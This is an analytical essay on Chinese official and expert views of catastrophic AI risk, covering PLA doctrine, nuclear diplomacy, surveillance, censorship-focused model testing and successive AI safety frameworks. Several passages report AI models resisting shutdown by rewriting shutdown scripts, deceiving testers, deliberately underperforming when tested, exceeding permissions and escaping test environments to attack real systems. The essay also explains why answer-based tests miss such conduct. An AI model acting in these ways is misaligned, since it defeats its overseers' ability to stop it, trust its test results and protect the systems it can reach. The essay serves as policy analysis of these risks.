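Chinese military writers describe modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave the army vehicles and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through computers and communications. In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up the third stage, "intelligentisation" (智能化), the use of AI and related technologies throughout the armed forces. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), another CSET study, reports that Chinese leaders see this stage as a chance to catch up with or pass the United States. Liu Guozhi, a general who had served on the Central Military Commission, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on the bend.

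Chinese writers expect AI to combine information from many sensors, find targets, guide swarms of drones and suggest decisions to commanders. This would reduce the time a force needs to observe events, interpret them, decide and act. Some expect autonomous machines to replace most of the people on the battlefield. This ambition is hard to reconcile with caution, because the promised advantage comes from acting faster than the enemy, which leaves people less time to notice mistakes.

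To learn what Chinese specialists thought might go wrong, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. The writers were addressing colleagues in Chinese, so they had little reason to pretend to be worried for foreign readers.

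Many of the experts thought the PLA was behind the American military. They listed ordinary obstacles such as poor data, weak sensors and communications that might fail in a major war. They also doubted the army's standards and testing, and did not trust AI systems to behave reliably in combat. Some feared that an unreliable system might attack civilians or its own side, or start or worsen a war. Bresnick discussed this research in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* and said that many Chinese defence experts feared "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, even to nuclear war. CSET had reported similar fears in another study of Chinese journal articles.

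A war set off by an automated system would be an AI catastrophe, so these writers were describing one form of catastrophic AI risk in professional military journals before ChatGPT caused general alarm about AI. They mostly discussed systems that misread a situation or break down under attack. An army has selfish reasons to care about such failures, since a missile that cannot tell a destroyer from a ferry is a poor weapon. The fear of uncontrolled escalation goes further, because a weapon could work exactly as designed and still push two countries into war faster than their leaders could stop it. AI that deliberately resists human control is a separate problem, and doubts about faulty targeting are weak evidence of what these officers think about it.

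It is also hard to say how common the doubts are. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so he could not use them to estimate how many Chinese specialists worry. Other articles were "exuberant", and many writers were both hopeful and worried. He did not claim that the writers influence policy. Censorship and caution about criticising the PLA would tend to hide doubts, which suggests that the published ones understate what people say in private. The articles are also at least four years old, and the technology has changed a great deal since.

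The PLA's published doctrine is less encouraging. The Special Competitive Studies Project's 2026 account found little support for restraint in it. This does not contradict Bresnick, because a writer who says that a system isn't reliable enough usually wants the army to improve it and then use it, and can be as eager for intelligentised war as General Liu. But published doctrine is a limited guide. When Bresnick wrote, the PLA had released no official explanation of how it would fight such a war, and it kept its definitions vague on purpose. Armies also rarely disclose which weapons they have decided not to build.

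So the PLA's specialists know that military AI can be dangerous, and the PLA spends at least some money on making it dependable. We don't know whether commanders would delay a useful system because of those dangers. The nearest thing to evidence comes from diplomacy.

### Nuclear weapons and the United Nations

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' summaries of the meeting included the point about nuclear weapons, so Xi had put his own authority behind it rather than leaving it to a diplomat or an expert committee.

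The promise covers only the decision to launch. It doesn't mention the systems that warn of an attack, identify targets or advise a leader with ten minutes to choose, and a false warning from one of those could cause a nuclear war even if a human makes the final decision. Neither side agreed to any inspection. Xi also gave up very little, because a Party that insists on absolute command of its army doesn't want a machine to decide when to launch. A leader who thought AI harmless could have agreed to the promise for the diplomatic credit.

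The statement is still some evidence that Xi cares about the danger, because leaders who believed in it but did not care would probably skip even a precaution as easy as this. It also specifically addresses AI and mass death, so it is more relevant than most of what Beijing says about keeping AI *anquan* and controllable.

China's position on autonomous weapons is harder to interpret. In April 2018, at United Nations talks in Geneva, its diplomats said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under the definition in a paper they submitted, such a weapon must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop once started, and be able to learn by itself and extend its abilities beyond human expectations.

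The last two features come very close to loss of control, and Chinese diplomats described them in an official paper four years before ChatGPT. But hardly any army would want a weapon that nobody could switch off. A ban that applied only to weapons with all five features would exempt almost every real system, including a drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch. The definition is consistent with two motives. Chinese diplomats may have wanted credit for supporting a ban without giving up anything the PLA planned to buy, or they may have thought that the uncontrollable weapon was the one that mattered.

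China has since called in general terms for more caution. In a position paper for the UN talks in December 2021, it urged governments to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. This advice suited China's interests, since it thought it was behind. In February 2023 China supported a short call for responsible military AI at an international summit in The Hague, but it did not endorse the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Two months later Xi agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima.

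Beijing has thus said that machines should not decide to launch nuclear weapons and that people should control other weapons, but it has been reluctant to accept detailed rules on what the PLA may build. This could be because it sees the danger but will not risk falling behind in weapons, or because it sees little danger and likes to appear responsible. A verifiable promise to stop developing a weapon the PLA wanted would help distinguish between these explanations.

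### Why fusion matters for trust

More practically, fusion makes Chinese promises about AI risk harder to check. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed not to train models above a certain size without testing them for dangerous abilities. Even if inspectors found that the best-known civilian laboratories were complying, they would still need to know whether a state defence company, or a university with both civilian and military contracts, was training a similar model elsewhere. With 1,560 known contract winners and an unknown number of secret ones, inspectors would find it hard even to list the places to visit.

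Civilian safety rules may also not cover military AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI leave out systems that companies sell to other organisations, so they would not apply to a small vendor that adapts a public model into a decision aid for a PLA command. Someone who looks only at chatbot regulation could therefore overestimate how careful the party-state as a whole is, and someone who looks only at PLA doctrine could underestimate it.

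Outsiders may have less evidence to study in future. Kania noted in 2023 that the Party was tightening its control of information and that foreign universities were losing access to China's main database of academic articles, which Bresnick used for his study. If the PLA also stopped publishing contract notices, researchers could no longer repeat the CSET survey.

Suspicion also harms safety efforts. After a House committee reported in September 2024 that federally funded American research was reaching China's defence sector, the University of California, Berkeley ended a partnership with Tsinghua and the University of Michigan ended one with Shanghai Jiao Tong, according to McFaul and colleagues. Both Chinese universities sell AI to the PLA, so there were security reasons to end the partnerships. But they are also leading centres of AI research, where an American seeking a Chinese colleague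 for AI safety research might well look first. Officials who assume that every Chinese laboratory belongs to the army will see any such cooperation as help for an enemy, and will lose a way to learn what Chinese researchers think.

Military-civil fusion is very weak evidence that China dismisses AI risk, because the policy doesn't depend on whether Xi believes that AI could cause a catastrophe. Chinese leaders wanted civilian industry to strengthen the army in 2007, when few people anywhere expected AI to become so powerful. They would want the same now if they thought AI harmless, or if they thought it extremely dangerous and feared that America would get it first. Governments pursued nuclear weapons for much the same reason, even though many of the people who built them were terrified of what the weapons might do.

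Some decisions inside the PLA would be much better evidence. If commanders fielded an autonomous system that their own testers had called unsafe, just to meet a modernisation deadline, that would suggest they gave the danger little weight. Holding a system back for two years because it ignored an order to stop during a test would suggest they took the danger seriously. Either decision would probably be secret, and public contract notices would show at most that somebody had paid for the test.

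## Does mass surveillance suggest carelessness about AI or a demand for control?

The PLA keeps most of its decisions about AI secret, but Chinese police forces have left a long public record of theirs because they buy much of their equipment through open tenders. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 government notices for surveillance equipment and services, dating from 2004 to May 2020. The notices show that local police wanted cameras, facial recognition software and databases to connect them, though officials often get less than they ask for.

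The best-documented system is in Xinjiang, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained the police app that feeds data into the platform and had a security company reverse-engineer it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app flagged people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had WhatsApp on their phones. Many of the rules were crude. For example, the app flagged people for investigation if they were driving a car registered to someone else.

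In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and arrested another 706.

Language models have since made it cheaper to monitor what people write. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 texts assembled to help a language model recognise sensitive posts, on subjects from Taiwan to police officers extorting money from businesses. OpenAI reported twice that year that it had banned apparently Chinese accounts whose users wanted help with surveillance tools. One user asked for a proposal for a system to track Uighurs' movements. These requests show what the users intended, though they don't prove that anyone built the systems.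 In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described the use of AI at each stage of Chinese criminal justice, from policing to prisons, and work on models that could monitor speech in minority languages such as Uighur and Tibetan.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against the Party's critics, involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In a study from the same month, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models and found that the Chinese models refused to answer far more often.

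### How police contracts feed AI companies

Facial recognition software improves with training on more video, and the police have far more video than any private company. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied what happens when the police share it with companies, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023). They compared companies that won police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras to companies that won them in places with few. After the contract, those with access to more data produced significantly more software for commercial customers.

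*AI-tocracy* (2023), which they wrote with Andrew Kao, examines whether the technology also helps the government keep control. It combines nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. After unrest broke out, the local police bought more facial recognition. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that sold it produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a contract than in the two years before, and they became more likely to export.

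The police in these studies bought AI in response to a specific fear, and the purchases apparently worked as intended, which looks more like deliberate policy than carelessness. Spending driven by the Party's wish for control also helped fund the growth of the facial recognition industry, which complicates the common idea that this wish holds back China's AI industry.

The studies' news records miss protests that censors kept out of the press, and police who buy more cameras may also be better at keeping reporters away. The data end in 2019 and cover software that does one narrow job, so they don't show whether the Party would be as pleased with a system that can make its own plans.

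### From cruelty to carelessness

Andreessen argued in 2023 that this record predicts carelessness, and his argument can be made stronger. In Xinjiang, officials detained thousands of people within a week because a computer had listed them. They can't have examined each case properly in that time, and they had little reason to try, because the detainees were the ones who suffered for any mistake. Officials with that habit might also put an unreliable system in charge of a power grid, and no independent court or newspaper would stop them.

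Censorship also silences some of the people who might warn about AI risk. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". Leaders who see AI mainly as a tool may ask how useful it is without asking whether it will always obey. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) describes the Party as treating advanced AI as "instruments of political control, economic dominance, and great-power competition".

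The record supports the charge that the party-state disregards people's rights. But the people in the camps had no power over the officials who sent them there, while an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody could stop would threaten the Politburo too. Even leaders who care only about themselves would want to avoid that if they believed it could happen.

A cruel government can be careful with one technology that could kill millions and careless with another, as the Soviet Union was. The Soviet government sent millions of its citizens to labour camps, yet it kept its nuclear weapons under strict central control and negotiated limits on them with the United States. It also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, whose deaths officials blamed on tainted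 meat.

Disregard for rights matters most for disasters like the Sverdlovsk leak, which killed ordinary residents of a provincial city. An AI accident that killed thousands in one province would not endanger the leadership much, nor would an attack abroad by someone using a Chinese open-weight model. A government that cares little about strangers' lives will spend less on preventing such events. Mass surveillance is therefore some evidence of carelessness about accidents and misuse, but much weaker evidence of carelessness about a loss of control, which would take power away from the rulers.

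### A party that should fear what it can't control

China's mass surveillance could suggest a demand for control over AI rather than carelessness about it. The Party spends heavily to prevent newspapers, companies and crowds from acting against its wishes, so it should be especially unwilling to tolerate an AI system that pursues its own aims.

China's first binding rules on algorithms came from a mild version of this fear. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces them to an official backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps let software choose what each person read. The Party thought this threatened its power to set the agenda. The resulting CAC rules required companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust lists of trending topics to reflect the government's priorities.

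Other concerns also shaped the rules. After journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery riders, officials added protections for workers. They also limited price discrimination and gave users the right to turn off recommendations. The next set of rules, on synthetic media such as deepfakes, required companies to label fabricated content that might mislead people and to register users under their real names. The CAC completed these rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and issued the rules on generative AI in 2023.

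Under all three sets of rules, companies must file information with the CAC. The 2021 rules created a registry for algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". Companies must tell the CAC how they trained the algorithm, on which data, and how they use it. They must also assess its *anquan* (safety or security) themselves. The CAC then publishes a shorter version of the filing.

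A chatbot for the public goes through a more demanding process. The company tests the model and submits the results, its test questions and its list of forbidden keywords to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there try the model themselves before sending the file to Beijing for a final decision. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials asked the models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects, and that approval could take months. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 generative AI services.

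National standards set out what companies must test for. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined the version released in March 2025. The standards cover 31 risks and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the company must update at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list.

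By number, most of the 31 are not political. An earlier version, published by the standards body TC260 in February 2024, also had 31. Eight came under socialist values, but these included violence and pornography. Nine were kinds of discrimination, seven were violations of individual rights such as privacy, five were commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and two concerned inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

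The pass marks show the priorities more clearly. Under the 2024 version, at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. A model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it was supposed to refuse, all drawn from the socialist values and discrimination categories. But it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of another sample that it was supposed to answer, which included questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company could not pass simply by building a chatbot that avoided politics.

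None of the 31 risks was an AI that resists human control. TC260 added a sentence advising companies to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for these dangers.

### Whose control?

Colville used the standards to question a hopeful view among Western researchers that China and the West increasingly mean the same thing by "AI safety". Seventeen Chinese companies had signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, and ten of them had helped draft the standards. He concluded that the companies probably understood the pledge as a Party-led project in which political security comes first. He also asked three Chinese models sensitive questions. When he asked them to recommend Uighur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised the government's work in preserving minority cultures.

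He was right that passing a Chinese safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe in the Western sense. His conclusion about the pledge is weaker, because a company can obey the censors and also worry about catastrophe. He noted that two scientists who worked on the standards had co-written a paper on international AI safety. This may only mean that China has a small group of experts who work on both. An expert whom the China Media Project interviewed in 2024 thought that Beijing had already stopped treating AI governance mainly as a way to manage public opinion. In September 2025, TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts understand AI risks.

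Colville ended by warning that AI could help an authoritarian government shape what everyone thinks. Some AI safety writers share this concern and count it as a catastrophic risk in itself. The outcome could be terrible and lasting, but it differs from a loss of control because some people would still be directing the AI. Those people might work hard to prevent a loss of control because they would have so much to lose.

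If a demand for control led naturally to fear of uncontrollable AI, that fear should be evident at the Ministry of State Security. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published his essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, as Beijing was also dismissing American calls for a slowdown, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). In David Cowhig's English translation, published on his blog (2026), Chen calls for treating innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement". The table lists Chen's six risks in his order, from the Chinese text on the financial site JRJ and from China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

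| | Risk | What Chen described | Main source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | Fake videos, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up conflict | Hostile forces |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos that make it easier to find software flaws and attack vital infrastructure | Foreign states and organisations |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Automated collection of Chinese data, and Chinese users who enter secrets into foreign AI products | Foreign spies and careless citizens |
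| 4 | Technological monopoly | Export controls, industry standards and closed systems that shut other countries out | "Some countries", clearly including the United States |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque or biased algorithms, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility and outdated laws | The technology and the people who run it |
| 6 | Warfare | Algorithms that help armies to see and strike more accurately, as in the war with Iran | Rival armies |

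Loss of control is not among the six. In all but the fifth, the danger comes mainly from people, most of them foreign. In the fifth, Chen was worried about bias and legal responsibility. His remedies included closer coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, laws specific to AI, and research on Chinese chips and software. He also wanted a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning.

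This is limited evidence against the idea that a wish for political control produces fear of runaway AI, because Chen's ministry exists to catch spies and protect the Party, and he was writing about the threats it is responsible for countering. The ministry raised similar concerns in 2023, when it named data leaks, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on the economy and the military, as Vanessa Cai reported in the South China Morning Post.

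The CAC, which built the censorship system, had given a different list two weeks before Chen's. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, told a press conference that China faced five kinds of AI risk, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first was that AI systems are hard to interpret and can fail unpredictably. On the second, she said people must be highly alert to the risk of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控), citing recent cases in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked real systems. Harmful content appeared only in the fourth, alongside the use of AI in dangerous biological research.

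The CAC's magazine returned to the subject that month in a survey of China's cybersecurity work. The survey described how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, in July 2026, and how OpenAI later admitted that the agent was one of its internal models. It added that an American model had refused to help with the emergency and that a Chinese one had solved it. The interest in loss of control may therefore come partly from pleasure at an American embarrassment. Still, officials who thought loss of control was science fiction would probably not have put it second on a list of national risks.

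Lee's division between agencies that want control and agencies that want speed helps explain the form of the filing system. Testing a chatbot's answers satisfies the agencies that want control and, since the CAC relaxed its rules in 2023, doesn't hold up those that want speed for long. Neither group gains much from a test for dangerous behaviour that might delay a model by half a year.

People on the side of speed can also treat fear of runaway AI as a nuisance. In its editorial *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), the business newspaper Yicai compared this fear to early anxiety about steam engines and cars, and said that China must not respond by slowing down. Yicai was much more concerned about who owns the data that personal AI agents use. But by September, Wang Lihong, who works for one of the agencies that Lee puts on the side of control, was talking about catastrophe as well.

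Confidence may be a bigger problem than indifference. A government used to getting its way could conclude that it would be able to switch off an AI that misbehaved. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up those responsible. Leaders who thought this way would care about staying in control but do little to prepare, because they would think they already had the means. They would fit none of the five attitudes neatly, since they would believe in the danger in principle but give it very little weight. From outside, they might look just like leaders who didn't care.

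### Would content controls stop a runaway system?

Suppose a Chinese company is testing a new agent on its own computers and the agent, like OpenAI's, breaks out and attacks another company. The company would not have had to file the model with the CAC. The generative AI rules cover services for the public, and the algorithm registry covers systems that might influence opinion or mobilise people. Neither covers an unreleased agent that is good at breaking into computers.

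The tests would not have caught it anyway, because they measure what a model says in reply to questions. An agent could give 2,000 perfect answers about socialism and then misuse its access to a network. A model capable of deceiving its makers would easily pass, since it is obvious which answers the examiners want.

Some Chinese specialists say much the same. Hu Naying (2026), in *AI越界警示* ("A Warning about AI Overstepping Its Bounds"), argued that safety work must move from constraining what models produce to constraining what they do. Hu works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and the article appeared in a newspaper of the state news agency. The academy's tests had found that some leading models would exceed their permissions and attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu pointed out that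 telling a model not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it, and that inspectors who read only an agent's final answer may miss what it did to reach it. Hu called for independent tests before release and whenever an agent gains tools or permissions, and for a requirement that a person confirm actions involving money, important data or industrial equipment.

Hu cautioned that the incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control. But the article came from an institute under a ministry that Lee says favors speed, and it recommends the kind of checks that the filing system lacks.

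Parts of the existing system could still be useful. Sheehan compares the algorithm registry to scaffolding, because officials who have learned to collect information about algorithms can reuse the method for each new set of rules. The CAC knows which companies run public chatbots, has staff experienced in examining models, and can keep a service off the market. Beijing could add a test for biological weapons or for escaping from a sandbox without building a regulator from scratch.

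Content controls also do more against misuse than against loss of control. A company that filters its training data for banned political texts could use the same methods to remove instructions for making pathogens more dangerous. Real-name registration would help police trace someone who asked a chatbot for such instructions. These protections are weaker for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without filters or registration.

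The Party's most drastic tool is the internet shutdown Kuo described. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities blocked most of the region's internet access for about ten months. A government able to do that could isolate a rogue AI system faster than most governments could. But it would have to detect the system in time, and it couldn't reach an agent that had copied itself to servers abroad. A national shutdown would also stop payments and deliveries and cut off access to hospital records, and AI Plus will increase that disruption each year. If police come to rely on AI to monitor the country, they may also have to rely on similar systems to detect a misbehaving AI.

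## What has Beijing done about catastrophic AI risk?

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China put loss of control second on its list of China's AI risks, while the minister of state security left it off his, but neither list imposed any obligations.

By late 2026, Beijing had gone as far as issuing technical guidance on catastrophic AI risk, but its binding rules and penalties mostly concerned other harms. Official acts differ widely in how much they commit a state. A speech commits it least, because the speaker can drop the subject a month later. A signed declaration commits it slightly more, since other governments can complain if China ignores it. A decision by the Party leadership counts for more inside China, where officials expect their superiors to judge them by it. Technical standards set out what companies should do in practice, binding rules let a regulator punish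 companies that don't comply, and enforcement shows whether the regulator will.

### What the leadership has said

Before 2024, Beijing did little about catastrophic AI risk beyond making statements. The science ministry's expert committee included human control in its 2021 ethical norms. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. That November, the government sent a vice-minister of science, a former AI researcher, to the British summit where China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration. Sheehan cautioned that China had other reasons to sign.

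The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 was a firmer commitment because it gave officials reforms to carry out. Its clause on supervising AI *anquan* appears alongside measures on disaster relief and biosecurity, which Sheehan took as a sign that the drafters had large-scale threats in mind.

The position of one clause can't prove much, though. It comes just after an instruction to officials to strengthen cybersecurity, so the drafters may have thought of AI partly as an extension of hacking. Sheehan suggested watching whether Beijing would create or strengthen institutions for frontier AI safety (the safety of the most capable models), and noted that regulators could require developers to test for particular risks. Two years later, Beijing had made some progress on institutions and much less on compulsory tests.

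On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, analysed the official summary. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before. He also called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which was much more specific than the Plenum's clause. Most of his speech was about development, including chips, software, tax incentives and talent. The summary did not mention AGI or even generative AI.

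Both scientists who lectured at the two Politburo sessions have warned about runaway AI. Gao Wen, who spoke in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. He and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". By 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. Zheng Nanning, who spoke in April 2025, is an expert in computer vision who had rarely discussed large models in public. Three months after the session, he warned at a Shanghai conference that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It is not known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

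Xi first attended that annual conference, the World AI Conference, on 17 July 2026. He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI stays under human control. He had endorsed human control since 2023, but according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger of AI. In January he had given the Politburo a similar warning about future technologies in general.

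The speech was partly diplomacy, addressed to an international audience. A Chinese industry bulletin reported that the signing ceremony for a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, took place the same week. The DigiChina contributors were also unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Xi's distinction between "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "secondary" ones is one hint that he might.

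Xi also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, largely repeating the Politburo summary of 2025. Two months later the standards body TC260 copied this passage almost word for word into new guidance for Chinese companies and regulators. The copying shows that the message was going to people in China as well as to foreign guests. It doesn't prove that anyone has built these systems, because Chinese officials often repeat a leader's phrases to show loyalty.

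### Three versions of the Framework

That guidance was the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. It contains the most detailed official account of how AI could escape control.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | First list of risks from the technology and its uses |
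| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | A principle of preventing loss of control; more on weapons, open-weight models and jobs; a system for grading risks |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Some models have already resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broken out of test environments; self-improving AI might outrun human control | Detailed guidance on agents and robots; AI that launches cyberattacks by itself; a call for shared norms on catastrophic risk |

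*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how the scenario changed between the first two versions. The scenario in version 1.0 resembles what Western writers had been saying about superintelligence for years, so the drafters might have included it just to look up to date.

That explanation works less well for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which describes reported incidents in which models refused an order to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script to finish their tasks. Other models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded that such behaviour made it harder to interrupt an AI system and to trust safety test results.

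These incidents also cast doubt on one of TC260's remedies. In 2.0, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). An off switch is much less useful against a model that can rewrite the shutdown script. TC260 also proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. This could make misuse harder, but it would do little about a model that resists control. Sheehan and Singer found the proposals on open-weight models unsatisfying because TC260 offered only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

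Several of the organisations that would have to enforce or obey any future rules helped to describe the danger. TC260 published version 2.0 of the framework with China's national computer emergency response centre, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. For version 3.0, it brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

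No version of the framework is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

TC260 still puts growth first. In 3.0 it called AI innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that proposed research into norms for catastrophic risk. It also listed foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The document could support almost any view of what Beijing means by *anquan*, which is a reason to rely on its passages about shutdown and deception rather than its title.

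Sheehan and Singer judged that version 2.0 was mainly meant for domestic readers. TC260 released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. At the United Nations the following week, Chinese diplomats promoted an initiative to spread AI through other countries' economies. TC260 released version 3.0 at the 2026 Cybersecurity Week. Both versions did, however, come with an English translation. If the government privately thought the danger was imaginary, it would have little reason to keep warning its own standards bodies and companies about it.

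### From guidance to rules

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn this guidance into technical standards and rules much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for new standards within four months of the first version. But its first completed standards covered the labelling of AI-generated content, and the national standards for chatbots released in 2025 dealt with political content, discrimination and other present harms.

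The gap was clearest in September 2025, when TC260 published both version 2.0, with its scenario of AI seeking power, and a guide to handling AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. It has four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. TC260 did not mention loss of control in the guide, but it told companies to form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report serious incidents to regulators. These measures could help if an AI agent escaped and someone detected it.

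A month later the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the government to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring, but gives developers no new duties. China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and later legislative plans were vaguer. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official said that research into broader AI legislation was speeding up, according to the Straits Times.

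Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or release of particular AI systems in extreme cases. He rejects developing first and regulating later, but admits that Chinese legal scholars do not agree on the need for a comprehensive law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The Party could probably stop a company without such a law, as the authorities did when they halted Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020. But a law could set conditions under which officials would have to consider stopping a company, even if their superiors wanted growth.

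The CAC and other agencies came closer to practical rules in May 2026, when they issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent and at recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. The phrase probably refers to an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions, such as by deleting a company's files, rather than an AI that takes power from humanity. But the same monitoring could help with both, and the guidelines cover the actions of agents, not only chatbot output.

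The next step may be mandatory standards. TC260's new working group on AI has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. At its first meeting, members discussed eight proposals for new projects, and the agenda also included two mandatory standards, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Companies can ignore recommended standards more easily than mandatory ones, so a mandatory test for dangerous abilities would commit the state much more than another edition of the Framework.

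Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not stepped back, because it keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The CAC can revise guidance faster than law, which helps when the technology changes every few months, but a company under pressure to release a model can decide that the guidance does not apply to it.

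### Who is pushing, and how much power they have

Chinese scientists and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, presenting it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its leaders include the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the researcher Zeng Yi, all of whom have warned that very advanced AI could be deadly. In 2023 Yao and Xue joined foreign scientists in calling on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

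The Association partly meets Sheehan's condition about new institutions. But the initiative came largely from experts, as the title *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests. The Association's Chinese name describes it as a "research network" and puts development before safety. It connects existing institutions and has no regulatory power to demand access to a company's model. Geopolitechs expected the new world organisation in Shanghai to replace it as China's main international voice on AI safety.

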